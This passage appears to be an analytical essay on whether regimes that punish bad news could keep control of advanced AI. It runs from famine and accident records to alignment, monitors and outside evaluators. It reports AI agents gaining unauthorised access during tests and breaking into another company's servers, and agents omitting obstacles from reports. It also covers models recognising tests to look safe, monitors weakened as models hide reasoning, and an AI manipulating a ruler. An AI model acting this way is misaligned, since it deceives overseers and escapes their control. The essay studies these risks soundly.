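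His method would also miss any plan fraud that followed Nove's law of equal cheating, since such fraud would not distort measured growth. More important, governments publish GDP figures for the world to read, and a regime that inflates them need not believe them. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly admitted that the official estimates were unreliable. Martinez's results are good evidence that autocracies make more false statements about their economies, but much weaker evidence that their leaders believe those statements.

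### Famine and the free press

The economist Amartya Sen made the strongest general claim that open government prevents disasters. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), he wrote that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. India had famines until the end of British rule, including the Bengal famine of 1943, but they stopped after independence, although the country remained very poor and had serious droughts. China was doing better economically than India in many ways, yet it had the largest famine on record, and its policies went uncorrected for three years.

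Sen's explanation combines information with incentives. Newspapers and opposition parties report hunger early, and a government that ignores them may lose the next election. Prevention is fairly cheap because famine mostly threatens a small, poor part of the population, and the state can pay these people to do public works so that they can buy food. As Sen discussed on OUPblog, famine typically threatens less than a tenth of the population, and its victims alone can hardly decide an election. He argues that public debate leads other voters to care about them.

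Critics have looked for exceptions. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) cites the Indian state of Bihar, where the harvest failed in 1966 and the authorities declared a famine in 1967. Other scholars regard Bihar as a success, because relief work and large shipments of American grain kept deaths far below those of 1943. In Sudan, perhaps a quarter of a million people starved in 1988 under an elected government, but most of them lived in a southern war zone where votes and newspapers gave them little influence. Malawi had been a multiparty democracy for eight years when hunger killed at least several hundred people in 2002. Like the dogmatic regimes, its government misjudged a food shortage because of bad harvest figures, in this case inflated estimates of root crops.

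Whether these cases refute Sen depends on what counts as a substantial famine and a functioning democracy. Sen limited his claim to a "functioning democracy" in the book quoted in Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005), and a defender could always say that a government that let its people starve was not functioning. Kenya avoided famine after independence without being a democracy, according to the same post. This suggests that other things can also protect a country, which is consistent with Sen's claim because he never said that every dictatorship has famines.

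The general pattern still holds despite these objections, since none of the proposed exceptions comes close to the Chinese death toll, but it may not extend to slower disasters. Sen and Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that the difference amounted to more deaths every eight years than the Great Leap famine caused. A free press is good at making sudden starvation a scandal, but it seldom reports on chronic malnutrition.

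### Industrial and nuclear accidents

No cross-national study settles whether dictatorships have more industrial or nuclear accidents than democracies. Nuclear accidents are too rare to compare. Of the three best-known accidents at power reactors, Three Mile Island and Fukushima occurred in democracies and Chernobyl in a dictatorship, but democracies also operated most of the world's reactors.

The broadest study of disasters in general, Tselios and Tompkins's *Can we prevent disasters using socioeconomic and political policy tools?*, used data on 224 countries from 1960 to 2016. Income, education and population density predicted disasters better than political factors did. The study also found very weak evidence that better governance goes with more disasters, perhaps because well-governed countries report more of them. Its database defines a disaster as an event that overwhelms local capacity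 and requires a request for outside help, so a government that refuses to ask could keep its disasters off the list. The method also compares each country only with itself at other times, so states that remained dictatorships throughout the period can provide little evidence about the effect of dictatorship.

*Public sector corruption and the probability of technological disasters* (Yamamura, 2011) has a similar limitation. Yamamura found that corruption makes industrial and transport disasters more likely, for example because inspectors sell licences to people who lack the skills. But he controlled for democracy only by allowing for fixed differences between countries, so his results cannot show democracy's effect. *Predictors of Societal Accident Proneness Across 92 Countries* (2016) reports that road deaths, workplace deaths and airline safety vary together, and that corruption and education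 predict all three. However, corruption is found in many democracies as well as many dictatorships.

The closest thing to a direct test is *Do sanctions spell disaster?* (2020), a study of countries under economic sanctions. Companies that lose revenue under sanctions are tempted to spend less on safety. The results indicate that damage from accidents rises under sanctions only in non-democracies, and the paper attributes the difference to voters, who can punish a government that lets safety rules slip. This supports the idea that accountability helps when money is short, but the study does not compare how often accidents happen in democracies and non-democracies in ordinary years.

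Economic policy also complicates the comparison. Blanton and Peksen (2018), in *Pro-Market Policies and Major Industrial Disasters*, studied 127 countries between 1981 and 2011 and found more major disasters where governments had adopted business-friendly regulation and opened their economies. Authoritarian governments can also make dangerous industries safer when they choose to. Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, gives the state much of the credit for how quickly China's coal mines became safer.

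Researchers could make progress by comparing rates of accidents that are hard to hide. Airline crashes per flight would be a good measure, because foreign passengers, insurers and manufacturers all learn of crashes, and the number of flights is known. Such a study would still have to separate the effect of dictatorship from that of poverty, since poor countries tend to have older equipment and weaker inspectors under any kind of government.

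## Whether a dogmatic regime could keep control of advanced AI

The accident records of dictatorships and democracies are too patchy to show which would manage advanced AI better. The claim that a dogmatic regime would lose control of it therefore rests on an argument with three premises:

1. To keep control of an advanced AI system, people must find its faults, report them to someone able to halt the work, and halt it even when that is costly.
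2. A dogmatic regime punishes the people who make such reports.
3. Nothing else can replace their reports.

If all three premises are true, a dogmatic regime that builds advanced AI will probably lose control of it. The argument also assumes that the AI will have dangerous faults.

### How hard alignment might be

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), by the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, reproduces a graph by his colleague Chris Olah that compares how hard AI safety might be with how hard other tasks are. The scale runs from trivial, through building a steam engine, flying the Apollo missions and solving P versus NP (a famously hard question in computer science), to impossible.

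Bad reporting would matter most if alignment is difficult but possible. If alignment is trivial, a regime could succeed with hardly any warnings, and if it is impossible, honest reports can at best persuade people to stop building advanced AI. Making steam engines safe was a problem between these extremes. Engineers made progress partly by studying boilers that had burst, and a country that hid its burst boilers would have learned more slowly.

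Hubinger considers most current models fairly well aligned but is very worried about future ones. Current models already have some serious faults. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had internet access because an outside contractor had set up the test environment wrongly. Anthropic blamed its own operational security and two alignment problems: the models reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. More capable systems will probably have faults worth reporting too.

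### From a fault to a halt

Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, sets out four steps by which developers might control what an AI system tries to do. First, they train it to follow instructions in safe situations, where it could not get away with serious disobedience. Second, they make sure it isn't just pretending to be obedient there. Third, they study how its behaviour carries over to dangerous situations, where disobedience could succeed. Finally, they give it instructions for those situations that rule out serious disobedience.

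Developers cannot fully test an advanced AI in dangerous situations, since a failed test could itself be the disaster. Someone has to judge from indirect evidence whether the system is ready, and such judgements are easy to bias. An engineer who sees two odd results in a thousand tests might reasonably call them noise or a warning. If the engineer knows that the leader wants the system running by a national holiday, Prendergast's model of yes-men predicts that the engineer will be more likely to report them as noise.

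A dictatorship has one advantage in halting AI development, because a ruler who believes a warning can stop every laboratory in the country without passing a law or fighting the companies in court. Moscow acted quickly after Chernobyl, as did Beijing after confirming human transmission in Wuhan, but in both cases the harm was already visible. If an AI system can resist correction, an order to stop it at that stage may come too late.

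The first premise therefore looks sound unless alignment turns out to be easy. It requires someone to report the faults, but a machine or a foreigner could do that as well as an employee could.

### Which reports a regime punishes

The second premise is too broad. The Soviet physicists who measured the control-rod effect at Ignalina apparently suffered no consequences. In China, the Communist Party's theoretical journal now carries warnings that AI could escape human control, so an engineer who says the same in general terms is repeating an approved opinion. Reporting a problem becomes dangerous when the report contradicts doctrine, blames someone powerful or threatens to delay a favoured project. A serious warning about a flagship AI system would probably do at least one of these.

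A regime could also exempt its AI engineers from the usual punishments, as Stalin partly did for his nuclear physicists. But the physicists faced a test that nobody could fake, and they passed it in August 1949 when their bomb exploded in Kazakhstan. AI capabilities can be equally easy to test, because it is obvious whether a program runs. Alignment is much harder to demonstrate, because a model that behaves well in a test may be aligned or may have detected that it was being tested. A ruler who tolerates free thinking only where it produces visible results would probably get a capable system before a controllable one.

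AI engineers may also need more freedom than the Soviet physicists had, because they might have to tell a ruler that training a model to praise him was making it less honest. The physicists never had to tell Stalin that Marxism was making the bomb unsafe.

### Five levels and a second channel

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how easily a warning can fail to arrive. Suppose it must pass through a team leader, a laboratory director, a company head, a ministry and the ruler's private office, and that each passes it on with a probability of 0.8. The probability that it reaches the ruler is

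0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33.

Nobody in this chain is especially timid, but two warnings out of three never arrive.

The ruler could add a separate channel, such as an inspectorate that reports directly to him and delivers a warning with a probability of 0.5. The ruler now stays ignorant only if both channels fail, so the warning arrives with a probability of

1 − (0.67 × 0.5) = 0.66.

This assumes that the two channels fail independently. That is unlikely, because the ministry's officials and the inspectors fear the same ruler. Suppose that half of all faults would embarrass the ruler, and nobody dares to report those through either channel. The hierarchy delivers 66% of warnings about the other faults, and the inspectorate delivers all of them. Each channel still delivers the same share of all warnings as before, 33% and 50% respectively, but together they now deliver only 50% instead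 of 66%.

A long AI programme will probably have more than one serious fault, so the last column of the table gives the chance that three separate warnings all arrive.

| Arrangement | One warning arrives | Three warnings all arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Five levels at 0.8 | 33% | 4% |
| Five levels, plus an inspectorate that fails independently | 66% | 29% |
| Five levels, plus an inspectorate that shares their fear | 50% | 13% |
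| Two levels at 0.8 | 64% | 26% |
| Five levels at 0.95 | 77% | 46% |

Cutting the chain to two levels helps almost as much as an independent inspectorate, and a ruler can shorten it just by meeting engineers. The last row could describe a fairly honest company in a democracy, which would still lose at least one of the three warnings more than half the time. Engineers may quietly fix a fault themselves, so not every lost warning leads to disaster.

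### AI agents that omit bad news

In the historical disasters, people wrote all the reports. Developers now also rely on AI agents' reports on their own work. These agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Although they have no careers to protect, their reports can still omit bad news.

In November 2026 OpenAI released two new models, described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. They scored about the same as their predecessor on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". A likely cause is that training rewards work that looks complete. The effect resembles that of a suppressed report, because a manager who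 receives a confident summary does not know that the agent never opened one of the files.

Agents can also behave worse in groups. Shen, Zhu and colleagues warned in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that agents trained individually for alignment can still act in misaligned ways as a team. In November 2026, Srinivasan and co-authors reported in *Aligning AI Teams* that much of the difference between teams and single agents on software and consulting tasks came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams did less checking, and they ignored or deflected problems more often.

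According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, one of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. Aristov, the Soviet official who believed sixty signatures from a meat-producing district, made a similar mistake when he treated a group's conduct as evidence.

Some of the remedies are easy to adopt and work under any government. OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. Srinivasan and co-authors found that naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. A dictatorship could copy these remedies, but it would still need someone who wants to read what the safety lead writes.

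### Training for agreement

Developers usually train AI models partly by grading their answers and adjusting the models to produce more answers like the ones that got high grades. The grader has the same role as the boss in Prendergast's model, and if the grader rewards agreement, the AI will learn to agree. In a dogmatic regime, a grader who privately doubts the official harvest figure will still mark it as correct out of fear for their own safety, so the AI will be trained partly on the graders' preference falsification.

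In the earlier harvest example, an official who knew that the yield was 4 tonnes reported 8.5 because the leader believed it was 10. Training could push a model to report the full 10. If the ruler later asked the model for an independent opinion, it would repeat his own belief in fluent prose with plausible supporting detail.

Such training might damage only the model's political answers. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, an account of Anthropic's research on the inner workings of models, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If training in doctrine is just as narrow, a model could recite the party's version of history and still report a server fault accurately. But the regime could not count on accurate answers to questions that are both political and technical,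 such as whether the leader's AI plan is safe.

Research of this kind might give rulers a tool they never had with human subordinates. Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. If the method becomes reliable, a ruler could compare a model's answers with what its internal activity suggests. But someone would first have to build a tool to reveal disagreement with the ruler, and then show him the results.

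### A single ruler to manipulate

In his book *Nexus* (2024), Harari argued that dictators are particularly vulnerable to AI, because an AI could gain power in a dictatorship by controlling what one suspicious person hears. It would not have to break out of a laboratory or defeat an army. His historical example is the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to the island of Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control the information that reached him. Sejanus in effect ran the empire for several years.

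Harari imagines a surveillance system that wakes a dictator at night to warn him that his defence minister is about to murder him, and asks for permission to kill the minister first. If the dictator refuses and the warning is true, he will die. If he always agrees, he becomes the system's puppet. He could appoint people to check the system, but they would gain power over him, which he wanted to avoid. In the United States, by contrast, an AI that had learned to manipulate the president would still have to deal with Congress, the courts, state governors and the press.

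Harari's argument is speculative, but it may not depend on his assumption that the AI wants power. An AI rewarded in training for pleasing the ruler could also keep him misinformed. A human adviser who controls the system's settings could use it to deceive him too, and this seems more likely in the near future than an AI with its own political ambitions.

According to the ancient historian Josephus, Tiberius learned of Sejanus's plot from a letter that his sister-in-law Antonia sent to Capri with a trusted slave. A modern ruler could likewise keep some sources that bypass the AI, or could consult several AI systems. If three systems each give a wrong answer 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong once in a thousand cases. If all three were trained on the same censored text, they might be wrong together nearly 10% of the time.

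### Monitors without careers

An automated monitor is the most promising replacement for an official brave enough to report problems, because it has no fear of being fired. OpenAI already uses automated monitors to look for misalignment when its GPT-6 Astra model works with tools. Lindsey writes that methods for translating a model's internal activity into text are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models.

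AI can also help fix flaws in AI models. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment on ten categories of failure, including privacy violations. For each category, Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and training data, and trained models to do better on public benchmarks. Claude found improvements in all ten categories without making the models less capable. A regime could run a similar process without asking any engineer to admit a mistake.

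Benchmarks only measure failures their designers have recognised, though. Researchers commonly test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A dogmatic regime would have to decide whether agreement with the leader counts as sycophancy. If it exempts the leader, the automated researchers will not correct sycophancy towards him or her.

A more basic difficulty is that even a good monitor depends on people to switch it on and respond to it, and they may have to respond quickly. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI said that its monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke in. But the system was not running. The warning about Chernobyl's control rods could have waited two years and still prevented the explosion, but at OpenAI, a warning held overnight by each of five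 officials in turn would have arrived after the break-in.

A regime could avoid this delay by letting the monitor stop the AI system itself. But every stoppage would cost money and take time, and most might result from false alarms. The official responsible for the monitor would have to explain each one to superiors, while a fault that the monitor missed might never be discovered. The official would therefore be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive. For a similar reason, the RBMK's designers had rejected a full shutdown at every alarm.

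Monitors are also getting harder to build. Many rely on a model's written reasoning, and Lindsey notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, so these monitors may have less to read. Automated monitoring still weakens the third premise considerably, because it could find many faults that frightened people would hide. It would do less to make a ruler accept the losses from stopping.

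### Suspicious rulers

A paranoid ruler has good reason to worry about an AI system that might disobey him. Stalin had several agencies check on one another, and a modern dictator could demand tests of an AI system before trusting it with weapons or the police. He might also refuse to give it much power. Anyone who thinks dictators would ignore the danger has to explain why people so sensitive to threats would miss this one.

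Dogmatic rulers tend to look for disloyal people rather than technical faults, which could make it harder for them to control advanced AI. When villages failed to deliver grain, Mao suspected hidden stocks, and the KGB is said to have put the search for enemies ahead of the safety of nuclear stations. A ruler with this habit might respond to a misbehaving AI by arresting its engineers for sabotage. That would leave fewer people who understood the system, and those who remained would be less willing to talk. In Egorov and Sonin's model, rulers who are afraid of losing office also tend to appoint less competent subordinates, which is a further difficulty because testing an advanced AI system takes a great deal of competence.

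Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 article by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes Anthropic's evaluation of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but Anthropic's researchers were suspicious and found that the model had become much better at recognising tests. When they subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with this recognition while the model was running, the rate rose to about 8%.

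Anthropic's researchers got a good test result and looked for reasons to doubt it. A paranoid ruler might do the same, but he would get his test results from people who had been hoping for 0%. Once they had that result, they could only get themselves into trouble by investigating further.

Suspicion would help most if it led a ruler to keep AI systems weak or under close human supervision. That would give him real control, but he would lose some of the advantages of advanced AI. If a rival country seemed to be gaining from its own systems, he would be under pressure to take more risks.

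### Copied models

A regime might not need to solve alignment itself. It could steal a model's weights or download an open model, which would retain some of the original developer's alignment training. It could also copy published safety methods. A regime that stayed a few months behind the leaders could let others find the faults in each generation of models, then read about the fixes. This may be the safest strategy available to a country with poor internal reporting, because it doesn't require anyone there to risk reporting problems.

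However, the copied model would not be aligned with its new owners. It might refuse to help track dissidents, or it might contradict the party's account of history. The regime would then have to retrain it, and the people retraining it might not know which of its good behaviors they were damaging. They would need someone to report the damage, which brings back the original reporting problem.

Some protection is also separate from the weights. OpenAI reduced its new models' omissions partly through instructions in Codex. A thief who took only the weights would not have those instructions, the monitors, or the staff who know how the model has failed before. A competent laboratory could rebuild much of this, and careful thieves might also steal the instructions.

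A regime can rely on copying only while someone else is ahead. Advanced AI, as defined here, can do AI research, so a regime could use a stolen system to build later ones. Those later systems would have faults that no foreign laboratory had studied. A regime that wanted to overtake its rivals would no longer be able to learn from their experience at about the point where the systems became most dangerous.

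### Unsolved alignment in open societies

Open societies have not solved alignment either. Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain models completely, which has proved difficult, and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team's newer tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that a new model with alignment scores similar to its predecessor's is a step backwards, because he expects tests to become more misleading and alignment to become harder.

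A free press would not make advanced AI controllable if current methods cannot control it. The argument about dogmatic regimes can therefore support only the claim that they are more likely to lose control than an open society with the same technology. The difference in risk would be small if alignment proved extremely hard.

Open societies expose more of their failures. Anthropic publicly reported the three incidents involving Claude on 30 July 2026. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a further failure, in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during testing. Anthropic said it planned to work with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, on an independent review. According to Henry, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days on site at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in.

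Some companies have since made outside scrutiny more permanent. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to employees' and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

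In the five-level example, evaluators like these provide a second channel of information, and they don't share the staff's fear because the company can't demote them. Their warnings reach the public as well as the chief executive, so they can have an effect even if the company's leaders reject them. But these evaluators have less power than bank examiners, who work for a regulator with legal powers, because they work under agreements with the companies they assess. A company that disliked their findings could decline to renew the agreement, and a published warning does not oblige anybody to halt the work.

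A dogmatic regime could also invite outsiders to evaluate its AI, but if they saw only what their hosts selected, they could make a dangerous system look safer than it is. The experts in Vienna in 1986 largely accepted the Soviet account of Chernobyl because they had little other information, and the first two expert teams in Wuhan missed the infections among hospital staff.

### Why loss of control is no comfort

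Other countries would not necessarily be safer if a fanatical regime lost control of its AI, because an AI accident can spread across borders. Fallout from Chernobyl reached Sweden within days, and the coronavirus had spread from Wuhan to Thailand before China confirmed human transmission. Software can travel much faster. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face got from a test environment into another company's servers.

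An AI system that escaped its makers' control might keep some of what they had taught it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a misaligned superintelligence with fanatical values as one danger. Such a system would no longer take orders from the regime, but it could still treat the regime's enemies as its own.

A regime can do terrible things with only partial control. Mao's government did not know how much grain the countryside had grown, yet its officials could still take it from the villages. Similarly, a regime might be unable to correct an AI system's deeper faults and still use it to find people and direct weapons at them. Frequent mistakes would not necessarily deter a government willing to punish the innocent, as Mao's was after Lushan.

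A regime that controlled advanced AI only temporarily could still have time to commit an atrocity, and AI could make it harder for anyone to intervene. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that internal protest did not overthrow the most totalitarian regimes of the past. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies brought down the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. Those regimes still needed many police and soldiers, who could have refused to obey, but a regime with reliable enough machines would need fewer people to enforce its orders.

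Other governments that shared safety methods with such a regime could therefore help prevent an accident that would harm everyone, but they could also make the regime's AI more obedient and so more useful for repression. Althaus and his co-authors, whose greatest fear is obedient AI controlled by fanatics, favour restricting access to computing power and protecting model weights from theft. These measures would reduce both dangers if they prevented the regime from getting advanced AI, but they would do little about a regime that already had it.
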